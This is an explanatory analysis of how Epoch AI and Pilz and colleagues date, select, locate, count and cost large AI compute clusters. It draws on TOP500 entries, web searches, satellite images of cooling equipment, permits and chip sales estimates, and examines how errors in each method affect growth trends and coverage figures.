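A cluster counts as operational once its owner can run work on at least 80 percent of its chips. Outsiders can rarely observe that moment, so Epoch AI uses the first date it can confirm the cluster was running, which is usually the date of the first report. Pilz and colleagues expect most of their dates to be a few weeks to a few months late, because owners may wait before announcing a cluster. Some dates could be too early, since owners also announce clusters that are not yet available.

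If every date were late by the same amount, the growth rate would not change, but the trend line would shift to the right and understate the size of clusters at any given time. With growth of 2.5× a year and a three-month delay, the line would be about 20 percent too low.

Reporting delays that change over time affect the estimated growth rate. If reports came one month late in 2019 and five months late in 2025, as companies became more secretive, six years of growth would appear to take six years and four months. A true annual growth factor of 2.5 would then be estimated as about 2.4, which is a fairly small error for such a large change in secrecy.

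Dating errors can distort the growth estimate more when they change a cluster's rank. In the invented example, B opens six months before C. If the first report of B came seven months late, C would appear to have opened first, and B would enter the list in third place behind A and C. The top-2 rule would then drop B, and the growth factor would fall from 1.93 to 1.79, even though every cluster's size was correct.

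Real record holders can follow each other even more closely. In Epoch AI's table of the largest sites, Google's site in Papillion becomes the largest on 11 August 2024, with 80,000 H100e, and Colossus passes it 22 days later. Meta's Prometheus becomes the largest on 27 February 2026, with 490,000 H100e, and New Carlisle passes it 24 days later. Epoch AI expects its dates for record holders to be within three months of the truth only 80 percent of the time, so Papillion or Prometheus may never have held the record.

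To allow for this, Epoch AI ran 1,000 simulations in which it randomly changed the dates and sizes of the sites before selecting the record holders. Each run could produce a different list of records, so the results include the uncertainty about which sites belong on the list. The middle 90 percent of the growth factors ranged from 2.3 to 5.1, around the main estimate of 3.3.

### Upgrades and retirement

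When a cluster in the older dataset expands enough to need a new entry, Epoch AI gives that entry its own opening date and links it to the previous entry. By its count, 29 of 482 entries build on an earlier phase.

The new entry covers the whole enlarged cluster. For example, Epoch AI listed the planned second phase at Abilene with about 300,000 chips, including 100,000 from the first phase. Adding the two entries together would count those 100,000 chips twice. To prevent this, Pilz and colleagues remove the older entry from their totals on the date the enlarged cluster opens.

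The study describes removing superseded entries only for the totals, so both the older and newer phases of a cluster can count in the trends. A company that expands in several steps can therefore influence the trends more than one that builds a cluster of the same final size all at once. If the older phases keep their places in the ranking, one campus can hold two of the top ten positions and displace another company's cluster.

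Clusters that have shut down also remain in the trend data, because closing a cluster does not change how large it was when it opened. The dataset has a column for decommissioning dates, which users can check to find the capacity still in operation at a particular time.

### Following one site through many dates

Epoch AI's estimates for Abilene in the data center database rise from zero in June 2025 to 130,000 H100e in September, 250,000 in December, 510,000 in May 2026 and just over 1 million by November.

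Companies often announce the final size of a site without saying when each stage will open, as Epoch AI noted when it launched the database. The dated estimates keep researchers from counting a site's full size too early. Assigning Abilene's full million to September 2025, when the first buildings opened, would have put the site at more than three times the record at the time.

A researcher can find the records by sorting the estimates for all sites by date and keeping each one that is higher than all earlier estimates. One site can set several records. The table in Epoch AI's analysis lists nine records from five sites up to the end of May 2026, including three from New Carlisle. A site's estimate can also fall. The estimate for Colossus 1 drops from 280,000 H100e in July 2025 to 210,000 in September, then returns to 280,000 in November. The cluster dataset could easily miss such a temporary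 fall because it adds entries only for upgrades.

Deciding when each stage has opened takes judgment. In satellite images of Abilene from 24 March 2026, the third and fourth buildings looked complete, and the fourth was due by then according to a regulatory filing. But Epoch AI did not count them because fewer cars were parked there than at the first two buildings, which it took as a sign that the new ones were still starting up.

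That judgment affected the site's rank. Epoch AI counts the two buildings from 23 May, when Abilene ranked fourth with 510,000 H100e. If they had been running in mid-March, the site would have held the world record, slightly ahead of Prometheus with 490,000, until New Carlisle reached 690,000 on 23 March.

Which cluster leads also depends on the date and the measure. In early November 2026, New Carlisle still led by IT power. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 from 946 to 1,246 megawatts, which put it first by both power and computing capacity. New Carlisle was second by power, and Abilene was second by computing capacity.

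### Which rule suits which question

The record rule is best for finding the largest cluster that anyone has built. Epoch AI describes the record as the limit of what the industry is "willing and able to build in a single facility". The record is useful for estimating the largest training run that a developer could fit on one site.

Few clusters set a performance record, and each record depends on one builder's decisions. In Pilz and colleagues' list of leading clusters, Summit is first in both June 2019 and June 2020, and only five clusters appear in the six years to March 2025. The last, xAI's Colossus, has eight times the performance of the cluster that led nine months earlier. If xAI had built a much smaller machine, a trend based on those few records would have looked very different.

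A top-10 rule spreads the estimate over more companies and clusters. In the invented example, cutting F from 100,000 H100e to 60,000 reduces the growth factor from 1.93 to 1.75 under the top-2 rule and from 1.78 to 1.57 under the record rule. The top-2 rule shows only a slightly smaller drop because its sample still has only six clusters. In a sample of 57 clusters, a single builder matters much less. The top-10 trend describes a typical leading cluster, so it is a better guide to the leading group's growth than to the size of the largest machine.

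Researchers need a lower threshold to estimate totals and shares. The eight invented clusters add up to 167,800 H100e, and the three record holders account for only 80 percent of that. The 1% rule leaves out only G, which is 0.5 percent of the total. G can badly distort a fitted line, where every cluster has equal weight, but it hardly affects a sum, where clusters count according to their size. A low threshold matters more when there are many small clusters.

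Limiting the sample to the largest clusters matters most for countries without a leading cluster. All the European Union's clusters in the study total about 50,000 H100e, a quarter of the capacity of Colossus alone. The EU's share could easily be zero if only the world's ten largest clusters were counted. Pilz and colleagues therefore calculate the shares of countries and sectors from all 470 clusters that pass their checks, including those that opened before 2019.

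## How are clusters found, and which ones are missed?

Most of those 470 clusters are in the dataset because their owners chose to publish information about them. Pilz and colleagues found them through an existing ranking of supercomputers and a large web search. Epoch AI's newer database also uses satellite images and building permits, so it can include sites that their owners prefer not to discuss.

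### The TOP500 list

Owners enter a machine in the TOP500 by running the LINPACK benchmark on it and submitting the result. Companies have little reason to do this. Pilz and colleagues point out that the test ties up hardware and engineers that could be training models or serving customers. A company that wants publicity can write a blog post about its cluster instead, and stay vague about how many others it has.

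The list's 64-bit test is also a poor guide to AI performance. Benchmarks such as HPL-MxP and MLPerf are closer to AI work, but few owners have adopted them.

Chinese owners stopped submitting machines in 2022. The United States had responded to earlier announcements by restricting trade with some of the organizations involved, including the companies Sugon and Phytium and several national supercomputing centers. Pilz and colleagues presume that owners wanted to avoid more scrutiny and sanctions. The list can't be used to track Chinese machines built since then.

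The Top500 list is still a useful source of candidate clusters. An entry usually gives the number of accelerator cores in a machine but not the number of chips, so Pilz and colleagues divided the total by the number of cores in each chip. For example, a machine with 1.32 million accelerator cores and 132 cores per chip would have 10,000 chips. They tested the method on machines whose chip counts they already knew. From the chip count, they could calculate peak FLOP/s at any precision without using the LINPACK score.

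### Searching the web

To find clusters outside the TOP500, Pilz and colleagues relied mainly on Google. They divided January 2019 to March 2025 into about 188 windows of 12 days each, so that a few famous machines would not fill the results. In each window they ran nine searches, such as "AI Supercomputer", "GPU Cluster" and "H100 Cluster", and kept the top 10 to 30 results from each. They also searched year by year for individual countries, with phrases like "Albania AI supercomputer".

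The nine searches could return at most 160 results per window, or about 30,000 over the whole period. After removing repeats, the researchers had more than 20,000 web pages left. They gave the text of each page to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and asked it to list every cluster mentioned, with its owner and the number and type of its chips. This produced about 2,500 candidates.

The researchers then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to find more sources on each candidate, and checked the candidates by hand. An Epoch AI employee rechecked more than 500 entries, focusing on outliers, most of the Chinese systems, and systems that were unusually large for their time. Manual checks can catch clusters that GPT-4o misread or invented, but not ones it missed.

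Other entries came from Epoch AI's database of notable AI models, which often names the hardware behind a model, and from MLPerf results, a marketplace for renting chips, and newsletters. Two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong. Pilz and colleagues keep the details of that search confidential because Chinese web pages cited in earlier public reports had disappeared or started serving malware.

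For the same reason, the public dataset leaves out the names of Chinese systems and, according to Epoch AI's documentation, rounds their figures to one significant digit, so a cluster of 14,000 chips would appear as 10,000. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check these entries unless Epoch AI gives them access to the original data.

Even a public announcement may not give an exact chip count. Amazon advertised clusters of "more than 4,000" A100s, and the cloud company Vultr offered "thousands" of MI300Xs. In such cases, Pilz and colleagues estimated the number and recorded their reasoning next to it.

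### From 825 entries to 57

The full dataset has 825 entries, and the trend lines use 57 of them.

| Reason for removal | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None (full dataset) | – | 825 |
| Below the 1% threshold (85) or outside the definition for another reason (14) | 99 | 726 |
| Possible duplicate of another entry | 92 | 634 |
| Not clearly on one campus | 36 | 598 |
| Existence less than likely | 15 | 583 |
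| Planned, not yet operating in March 2025 | 113 | 470 |
| Began operating before 2019 | 81 | 389 |
| Outside the top ten at opening, by 16-bit performance | 332 | 57 |

Removing planned clusters changes the totals most. They would have added about 920,000 H100s to the 830,000 H100s and H200s in operating clusters, more than doubling the dataset's count of its most important chip. Many of those H100s may not have existed at the time.

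Pilz and colleagues describe the 726 entries left after the first filter as 501 systems from 2019 to 2025 and 225 older ones, but some of those 225 must date from 2019 or later. The 113 planned clusters could not have opened before 2019, so they must all be among the 501, and removing them leaves 388. Yet the study analyzes 389 systems from 2019 onward, even after removing duplicates and doubtful entries. The mistake is probably only in the description, since the filter counts add up.

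### How much the 2025 sample covers

Pilz and colleagues estimated their coverage by comparing the number of chips in the operating clusters in their dataset with published estimates of how many had been made by the end of 2024.

| Chip | Estimated production | In the dataset | Coverage reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 20–37% |
| NVIDIA A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
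| AMD MI300 series | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| Google TPUs | Over 4 million | 95,000 | Under 4% |
| NVIDIA H800 and A800 (for China) | Over 200,000 | 2,000 | Under 1.5% |
| NVIDIA H20 (for China) | 1 million | 0 | 0% |
| Total, including some other chips | 9.6–13.1 million | 1.2 million | 9–12.5% |

The H100 percentage range is slightly too high for the numbers given with it, since 830,000 is 18 to 33 percent of 2.5 to 4.5 million. The production estimates are also rough, which is a bigger problem. The TPU figure combines a report that Google produced about 2 million TPUs in 2023 with an assumption that it produced the same number in 2024.

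The total also counts every chip equally, but at least 30 percent of the estimated chips were TPUs, and each TPU of that period was slower than an H100. The dataset's share of all computing power may therefore have been higher than its share of all chips.

Coverage also differs greatly between companies. Pilz and colleagues' dataset included 149,000 of Meta's reported 350,000 H100s, or 43 percent. It included 14 to 25 percent of Microsoft's and about 5 percent of Google's, not counting Google's TPUs. It included 3 percent of the NVIDIA chips reported for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and none of those reported for Apple or Tencent. Across the eight companies they checked, coverage was 14 to 16 percent.

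The study's summary gives a figure of 10 percent for Amazon's cloud division, but its table gives zero. The summary probably includes one of the company's unconfirmed 20,000-H100 clusters, which would be exactly a tenth of the 200,000 H100s reported for Amazon.

These comparisons by company and by chip both rely partly on the same estimate of H100 production. Pilz and colleagues estimated Microsoft's stock by multiplying that estimate by 19 percent, the share of NVIDIA's sales they assumed went to Microsoft. If the production estimate is wrong, both coverage figures are wrong in the same direction.

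The study's coverage of China was 14 percent in 2020, 10 percent in 2023 and 20 percent in 2024, measured against an estimate of the country's total 16-bit performance from the market research firm IDC. True coverage of Chinese AI supercomputers is probably somewhat higher, because IDC's total includes hardware that would not meet the study's definition.

They also looked for the clusters behind the 25 largest known training runs as of March 2025, and found a plausible match for 12. For three of these, including xAI's Grok-2, they had a cluster that fitted the description but no confirmation that the developer had used it. Another three clusters, including the one behind Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, were in the dataset only because the developer had described the hardware when it reported the model, so those matches aren't evidence that the search was good at finding clusters.

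The remaining six matches are stronger, although three of them are Meta models that probably used the same two clusters. The dataset had no match for any of the three Claude models on the list, and it had a match for only one of OpenAI's four models, GPT-4. The researchers found a plausible match for about two-thirds of the 25 largest Chinese training runs.

The overall estimate of 10 to 20 percent is a judgment based on all these comparisons. The average was 11 percent across chip types and 15 percent across companies.

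### Why owners publish or stay silent

Coverage of TPUs is low for commercial reasons. NVIDIA and AMD sell chips to many customers, so they benefit when a customer announces a successful cluster. Until recently, Google kept its TPUs for its own data centers, where it used them or rented them out, and it gained little from describing more than a few large installations. Amazon and Microsoft are in a similar position with the chips they design for themselves.

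A company may announce its largest cluster to impress investors or recruits. It has much less reason to describe its tenth largest, and listing every cluster would reveal its total capacity to competitors. Governments tend to be more open about their machines, so the dataset probably covers government clusters better than company ones.

Sanctions give cluster owners in China another reason not to disclose their hardware. The United States restricted exports of AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled in more than 100,000 AI chips in one year, and an owner of smuggled chips would be unlikely to report them publicly. Some owners of legally imported chips may also prefer to avoid attention.

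The number of Chinese systems added to the dataset fell in 2021 and 2022 but rose again in 2024, and coverage stayed between 10 and 20 percent by the IDC comparison. So secrecy doesn't seem to have made the search for Chinese clusters much less successful, though it may have made the entries less informative. Chinese announcements often omit the type or number of chips, and some give only a number of server racks. For example, the researchers identified two Tencent clusters but could not find out the hardware or speed of either.

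The search was more likely to find some clusters than others. The researchers worked mainly in English and Chinese, so they could easily have missed a cluster announced only in Japanese or Arabic. Three of their nine search terms named NVIDIA chips (the V100, A100 and H100), and none named a TPU or an AMD chip.

Pilz and colleagues think the chip names made only a marginal difference. Coverage of AMD's MI300 chips is 18 percent, higher than that of A100s, but this supports their view less than it seems to, because most of the MI300 chips found are in one government machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. El Capitan has about 44,500 of them, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), a guide to Epoch AI's estimates of worldwide chip sales. Without it, coverage of the MI300 series would be about 8 percent. Companies' AMD clusters were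 therefore harder to find than the table suggests, and the search terms could be part of the reason.

### Satellite images and permits

Data centers that companies don't announce can still be found because their cooling equipment is hard to hide. Epoch AI's June 2026 table of data centers lists 11 Google sites with about 940,000 H100e in total operating by the end of March, although Google is one of the companies the 2025 study covered worst.

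Epoch AI usually learns of a site from company announcements, news, social media or other databases, and then looks for it in satellite images. For example, after the New York Times reported that Amazon was building data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched a known Amazon data center in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in New Albany, they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers.

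An AI data center can look like a warehouse or a factory from above, so the researchers look for rows of cooling units with large fans, backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation nearby. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs, but the researchers need commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less to count the fans on a cooling unit.

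Permits provide some details that the images can't show. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so an American data center normally needs an air quality permit. The application lists the number of generators and their capacity, and may also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Owners often install enough generators to run the whole site, but they install far fewer at some of the largest sites, so the researchers compare total generator capacity with other evidence.

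Few sites have as much evidence as Stargate's in Abilene. Epoch AI had six estimates of the power each building there could draw, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

### From fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much computing equipment a building can run. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity depends on the type of unit, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates:

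IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling system must also remove.

One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model estimates that the towers can remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit for the building lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of heat removed for every three gallons per minute, which gives 211.7 megawatts, within 1 percent of the model's estimate.

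Most estimates are less accurate. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as one based on a known number of chips, the cooling model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. The researchers had adjusted the model using some of these figures, so the errors at new sites could be larger. They expect 80 percent of their IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

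Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin data center for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. The cooling model doesn't work at all for Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious cooling equipment outside, even though one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

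If the owner hasn't disclosed the chips, Epoch AI infers the type from what the company was buying about three months earlier, and then calculates the number:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads account for the other parts of each server and for the equipment outside the servers. For chips not made by NVIDIA, Epoch AI assumes they add a combined 74 percent to the chip's own power. At Anthropic's Lake Mariner site, for instance, 210 megawatts corresponds to 125,600 of Google's TPUv7 chips, at about 1,670 watts each, including overheads. Those chips are equivalent to 293,000 H100s.

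A wrong guess about the chips can make the estimate of computing capacity wrong even if the power estimate is good. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, the estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e on 6 November 2026, while the estimate of its power hardly changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts. Epoch AI had assumed the site held about 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. It now thinks the site has only 23,000 of those, along with a mixture of others, including more than 80,000 of NVIDIA's slow H20s.

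### Commercial trackers

Commercial analysts may well know about more sites than Epoch AI does, but outsiders can see only the findings they release. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026), for example, tracks proposals for sites of more than 100 megawatts, but the full report is for clients. The public summary puts North America's share of proposed power at 64 percent in the first half of 2026, down from 80 percent in 2025. Unlike a count of working data centers, a count of proposals also includes sites that developers may never build.

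Some public data comes from commercial sources. Epoch AI learned of Google's Goodnight data center in Texas from Aterio, a data company, and uses figures from Omdia and SemiAnalysis in its estimates of chip sales.

### Counting all the chips

Any coverage figure is a share of the world total, which Pilz and colleagues had to piece together from press reports. Epoch AI now uses its own database of chip sales, which it released on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

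For NVIDIA, the calculation starts with revenue. The company reported $102.3 billion from AI computing products in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. If four-fifths of that came from H100s and H200s at an average of $28,200, NVIDIA sold about 2.9 million of them. You et al. do this calculation in more detail for each quarter. They use the company's comments to divide revenue among chip types, and they estimate prices from press and analyst reports.

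You et al. could compare their estimates with a statement by Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s outside China, and 6 million processors of the next generation, Blackwell. He counted each Blackwell chip as two processors, so the second figure means 3 million chips. You et al. had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8 percent above and 15 percent below his figures.

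Google doesn't publish the number of TPUs it buys, but most of what it spends on them goes to Broadcom, which handles their production. You et al. estimate from Broadcom's revenue that Google spent roughly $12 billion on TPUs in 2025. To get the selling price, they estimate what each TPU costs to make and add a profit margin of about 60 percent of that price. For example, a chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500. They then divide the spending by the selling price to estimate the number of chips.

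The Amazon estimate is partly circular. In its data center research, Epoch AI estimated that two campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, had 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. You et al. judged that these were about half of all Trainium2s and therefore estimated a total of 2.5 million. If Epoch AI uses that total to calculate its coverage of Amazon's Trainium2s, the result will be about half, largely because the total was based on that assumption.

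For Huawei, You and colleagues combine analysts' estimates, which disagree widely. SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascend chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department put the figure at 200,000. You and colleagues settled on 800,000. AMD is easier to estimate because it disclosed that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024.

Epoch AI's estimates begin in 2022 for NVIDIA, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other three designers, and smaller designers are missing. This makes the total too low and coverage too high. But You and colleagues don't subtract chips that have failed or that owners have retired, which makes coverage look too low. Older chips are a small part of the total because sales have grown so fast, so neither error is likely to be large.

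Revisions can matter more. In January 2026, You and colleagues decided that Google had switched to newer TPUs faster than they had thought, and raised their estimate of the computing power of all TPUs by 36 percent. Such a revision lowers coverage even if Epoch AI still tracks all the same data centers.

### How coverage rose from 15 to 46 percent

When Epoch AI launched the data center database in November 2025, its 13 sites had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered worldwide, a share Epoch AI reported as about 15 percent. The share was 26 percent by the end of March 2026. Epoch AI put it at 44 percent in September, with 86 sites, and at 46 percent on 3 December. The December estimate has a wide interval, so the two-point rise since September means very little. The increase since the launch is too large to be estimation error, since the database now has more than seven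 times as many sites.

Coverage rose both because researchers found more sites and because the sites they already tracked grew faster than the world total. Five of the launch sites (New Carlisle, Colossus 2, Prometheus, Abilene and Microsoft's site near Atlanta) had about 1.2 million H100e in early November 2025 and 2.1 million at the end of March, according to the June table. Over the same period, the capacity that Epoch AI had located rose from 2.5 million to 5.2 million, so construction at those five sites accounts for about a third of the increase. The other launch sites may have grown too, in which case construction at tracked sites could account for more.

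Much of the rest of the increase in coverage came from research. The launch database left out several foreign sites that were already running. Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, China, had 66,000 H100e by September 2025, and Oracle's in Batam, Indonesia, had 40,000 by May. Their hardware was already part of the world total, so when Epoch AI added them later, coverage rose without any new construction.

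The total also rose, from about 15 million H100e at the launch to 20.2 million in the March estimate, partly through new sales and partly through revisions such as the one for TPUs. If Epoch AI had located no more capacity in that time, its coverage would have fallen to 12 percent.

The change log helps separate these causes because it lists new sites, construction progress and revisions under different headings. For example, Epoch AI raised its figure for Abilene from 509,000 to 764,000 H100e on 28 October 2026 and marked the change as a revision. On 1 November, it raised the figure to just over 1 million and marked that change as construction progress. Someone who compared only the totals before and after would have thought that half a million H100e had come online in less than a week.

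Comparing dates within a single version of the database avoids most of this problem. When Epoch AI adds a site that has been running for a year, it also adds estimates for earlier dates, so the site appears in last year's total as well as this year's. The totals still need some checking because the June table includes an entry named "TEST for cooling quantities" with the same dates and sizes as Google's Omaha site. Adding up the whole table would count Omaha twice.

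Researchers are also likely to know less about the most recent months, because permits, images and news reports take time to collect. Small sites are the hardest to find at any date. Epoch AI expects data centers below 100 megawatts to hold a significant amount of computing capacity together, and it is using more satellite images to look for them. It is more confident about the largest sites, and estimates in *Largest AI Data Center* that the database includes most of those that have held or will hold the record for computing capacity between 2024 and 2028.

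## How is the cost of a cluster estimated when the price is secret?

Companies seldom publish the cost of a cluster, and they negotiate chip prices in private. Pilz and colleagues therefore estimate most costs from the number of chips, while Epoch AI estimates the costs in its data center database from electrical power.

### From the price of a chip to the cost of a cluster

When an owner has published the total hardware cost, Pilz and colleagues use that figure. Otherwise they calculate:

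hardware acquisition cost = chip price × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The chip price is the latest one they could find from before the cluster opened. The three multipliers account for servers, networking and discounts.

The first two multipliers come from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024). AI chips run inside servers, which also contain ordinary processors, memory and the links between chips. NVIDIA sells a complete eight-chip server called the DGX, so Cottier and colleagues divided its price by the price of eight separate chips. The ratio was 1.54 for the P100, 1.69 for the V100 and 1.66 for the A100. Pilz and colleagues multiply the price of every chip by the average, 1.64.

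The 1.23 multiplier accounts for the cables and switches between servers. Cottier and colleagues assumed that this equipment makes up 19 percent of a cluster's hardware cost, based on NVIDIA's reference design for H100 clusters. Servers make up the other 81 percent, so the server cost is multiplied by 1 / 0.81, or about 1.23. An expert they consulted suggested 10 to 20 percent for A100 clusters, which would give a multiplier between 1.11 and 1.25.

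Large buyers often negotiate a discount. Pilz and colleagues assume it is 15 percent, so they added the 0.85 multiplier. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the later documentation for the same dataset, keeps all three multipliers.

Servers and networking together raise the cost per chip to about 1.71 times the price of the chip alone. Colossus had 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip including its share of the servers and networking. Dividing by 1.71 gives about $20,400 for the chip alone.

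A price of $20,400 is low for an H100. According to Epoch AI, Jensen Huang said NVIDIA had earned $100 billion from 4 million H100s and H200s, an average of $25,000 each. SemiAnalysis reported prices of $20,000 to $23,000 in September 2024, after NVIDIA had cut them. If the $20,400 already includes a large buyer's discount, taking off another 15 percent counts the discount twice.

But the server multiplier is probably too high for the H100. In one cost breakdown that Epoch AI cites, an eight-chip H100 server costs only 38 percent more than its chips. The two errors almost cancel, since 1.64 × 0.85 is 1.39, close to the 1.38 in that breakdown.

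Other price reports give somewhat different totals for Colossus:

| Starting point | Cost per chip with server and networking | Total for 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues' estimate | $35,000 | $7.0 billion |
| SemiAnalysis's 2025 server price for the largest buyers ($190,000 for eight chips) | $29,200 | $5.8 billion |
| Huang's average chip price, plus 38 percent for the server | $42,400 | $8.5 billion |
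| Public listings of H100 servers (about $35,000 per chip) | $43,100 | $8.6 billion |

The last three rows use the same 1.23 multiplier for networking. All the chips are priced as H100s, although about 50,000 were probably H200s, which cost a little more. The $7 billion estimate is reasonable, but the true figure could easily be $1 billion or $2 billion higher or lower.

### Costs the formula leaves out

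The formula excludes the building, its power supply and cooling, electricity, maintenance and staff. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate of $11.7 million per megawatt for building a data center. At that rate, building a 300-megawatt site like Colossus would add $3.5 billion, half the cost of the hardware. xAI may have paid less because it converted an existing factory.

Electricity costs much less than the hardware. Epoch AI models a typical American data center with one gigawatt of IT power and assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that the equipment draws 71 percent of its maximum power on average, and that cooling and other overheads add 14 percent. The electricity bill then comes to about $590 million a year. At the same rate, electricity for Colossus, which has roughly 284 megawatts of IT power, would cost about $170 million a year, or 2.4 percent of its hardware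 cost.

### How wrong an estimate can be

Pilz and colleagues expect the true hardware cost to be within a factor of about three of their estimate in 90 percent of cases. For an estimate of $7 billion, that range is roughly $2.3 billion to $21 billion. It is much wider than the range in the table because many clusters use chips for which less price information is available than for the H100.

Manufacturers rarely publish wholesale prices, so the researchers rely on prices from retailers and expert reports, which vary by seller and date. The latest price they can find may also be outdated by the time the owner buys the chips.

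Google's TPUs are especially hard to price because Google did not sell them during the study period. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a TPU v4 cost about $2,200 to make and that a comparable NVIDIA chip would have sold for about $12,100. They took the geometric mean of the two figures (the square root of their product), which is about $5,200. Epoch AI later estimated that Google paid its suppliers about $3,400 per chip. A cluster of TPU v4s would look about 50 percent more expensive under the earlier estimate than under the later one.

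Even a reported price can be ambiguous. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI reportedly will spend $18B+ more on Nvidia chips* (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that xAI would spend at least $18 billion on 300,000 processors for Colossus 2, not including servers. That is $60,000 each, well above the $43,000 that Epoch AI estimates for NVIDIA's B300. But NVIDIA also sells "superchips" that combine two of these processors, and HSBC analysts put their price at $60,000 to $70,000. If the 300,000 figure refers to superchips, xAI was buying 600,000 processors at $30,000 each.

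### Why reported costs are a biased check

Pilz and colleagues found large differences between their estimates and the costs owners reported. But most of the reported costs come from public projects, and national laboratories often get bigger discounts than companies. Oak Ridge reportedly paid close to half price for Summit's chips. According to a report that Pilz and colleagues cite, companies have historically paid 1.5 to 2 times as much per chip as national laboratories.

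Suppose a chip has a list price of $10,000 and a laboratory pays $5,000, while a company would pay $7,500 to $10,000. A researcher who adjusted the formula to match the laboratory's price would apply a 50 percent discount and underestimate the cost of the company's cluster by a third to a half.

Some published costs are also planned contract values rather than what the owner finally paid, and some include several years of operating costs. Including operating costs can make a public machine look more expensive and hide part of its discount. Pilz and colleagues left out reports they found too unclear, but they expect some ambiguity remains.

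They chose the 15 percent discount partly because it brought their estimates closest to the reported costs, so agreement with those costs is weak evidence that the formula works. They also cite analysts at the bank Citi, whose figures imply that Microsoft paid 33 percent less than other customers. If Microsoft and the customers paying full price bought equal amounts, the average discount would be about 16 percent. That supports 15 percent as an average, but the largest clusters belong to the kind of buyer most likely to get a larger discount.

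### Which errors affect the growth rate

An error that changes every cluster's estimated cost by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. If all the hardware cost twice as much as estimated, Colossus would have cost $14 billion, but the leading clusters' costs would still have grown 1.9× a year.

Random errors also have a limited effect, because they partly cancel out. If 57 clusters were spread evenly over six years and each had an independent error as large as Pilz and colleagues expect, the errors alone would give a 90 percent range of about 1.7 to 2.1 around a growth factor of 1.9. The study's 90 percent interval is similar, at 1.8 to 2.1.

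An error that changes over time is more serious, and the standard interval doesn't account for it. Pilz and colleagues assume a 15 percent discount throughout. Suppose the true discount rose steadily from 15 to 33 percent over six years as companies placed larger orders. Buyers would then pay 67 percent of the listed price at the end instead of 85 percent, so the true final cost would be 0.79 times the estimate. That is equivalent to a factor of 0.961 a year over the six years, which would reduce an estimated annual growth factor of 1.92 to about 1.85.

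The server multiplier could have a similar effect. If its true value fell from 1.64 to 1.38 over the same period, the estimate would fall from 1.92 to 1.87. Both changes together would reduce it to about 1.79, just below the published interval.

A wrong chip price can also change the slope, because clusters that open around the same time often use the same chip. Suppose H100 clusters make up the last third of a sample spread evenly over six years, and the price used for them is 20 percent too low. Their true costs are 1.25 times the estimates, so correcting the price raises the end of the trend line and changes an annual growth factor of 1.9 to about 2.0. Adding more H100 clusters wouldn't reveal the mistake, since they would all have the same error.

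Government machines were prominent among the leading clusters in 2019, but company machines dominated by 2025. If the formula correctly estimates what companies paid, part of the growth in cost comes from this shift toward buyers who pay more for the same chip. That part is a real increase in spending, but not an increase in hardware.

Outside price data gives some support to the study's cost trend. Pilz and colleagues found that cost grew 1.9× a year and the number of chips 1.6×, so the cost per chip grew about 1.19× a year. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, or about 1.21× a year over nine years. The comparison covers only two NVIDIA chips, so it can't rule out the changes in discounts described above.

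### Cost per gigawatt

The data center database uses a simpler method, which Epoch AI applies to every site:

capital cost = IT power in gigawatts × $38 billion

This is the full capital cost, with $26 billion for computing equipment and $12 billion for construction. Researchers can use this method without knowing which chips a site has, as long as they can estimate its power.

The cost per gigawatt depends on which equipment's power is counted. When Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025, it gave a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Epoch AI assumes that all the IT equipment, including servers, uses 1.14 times as much power as the servers alone, so this is equivalent to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Comparing an earlier figure for server power with a later one for IT power would therefore make data centers seem to have become cheaper even if their cost hadn't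 changed. The cost per gigawatt of total facility power, which also includes cooling, is about $30 billion.

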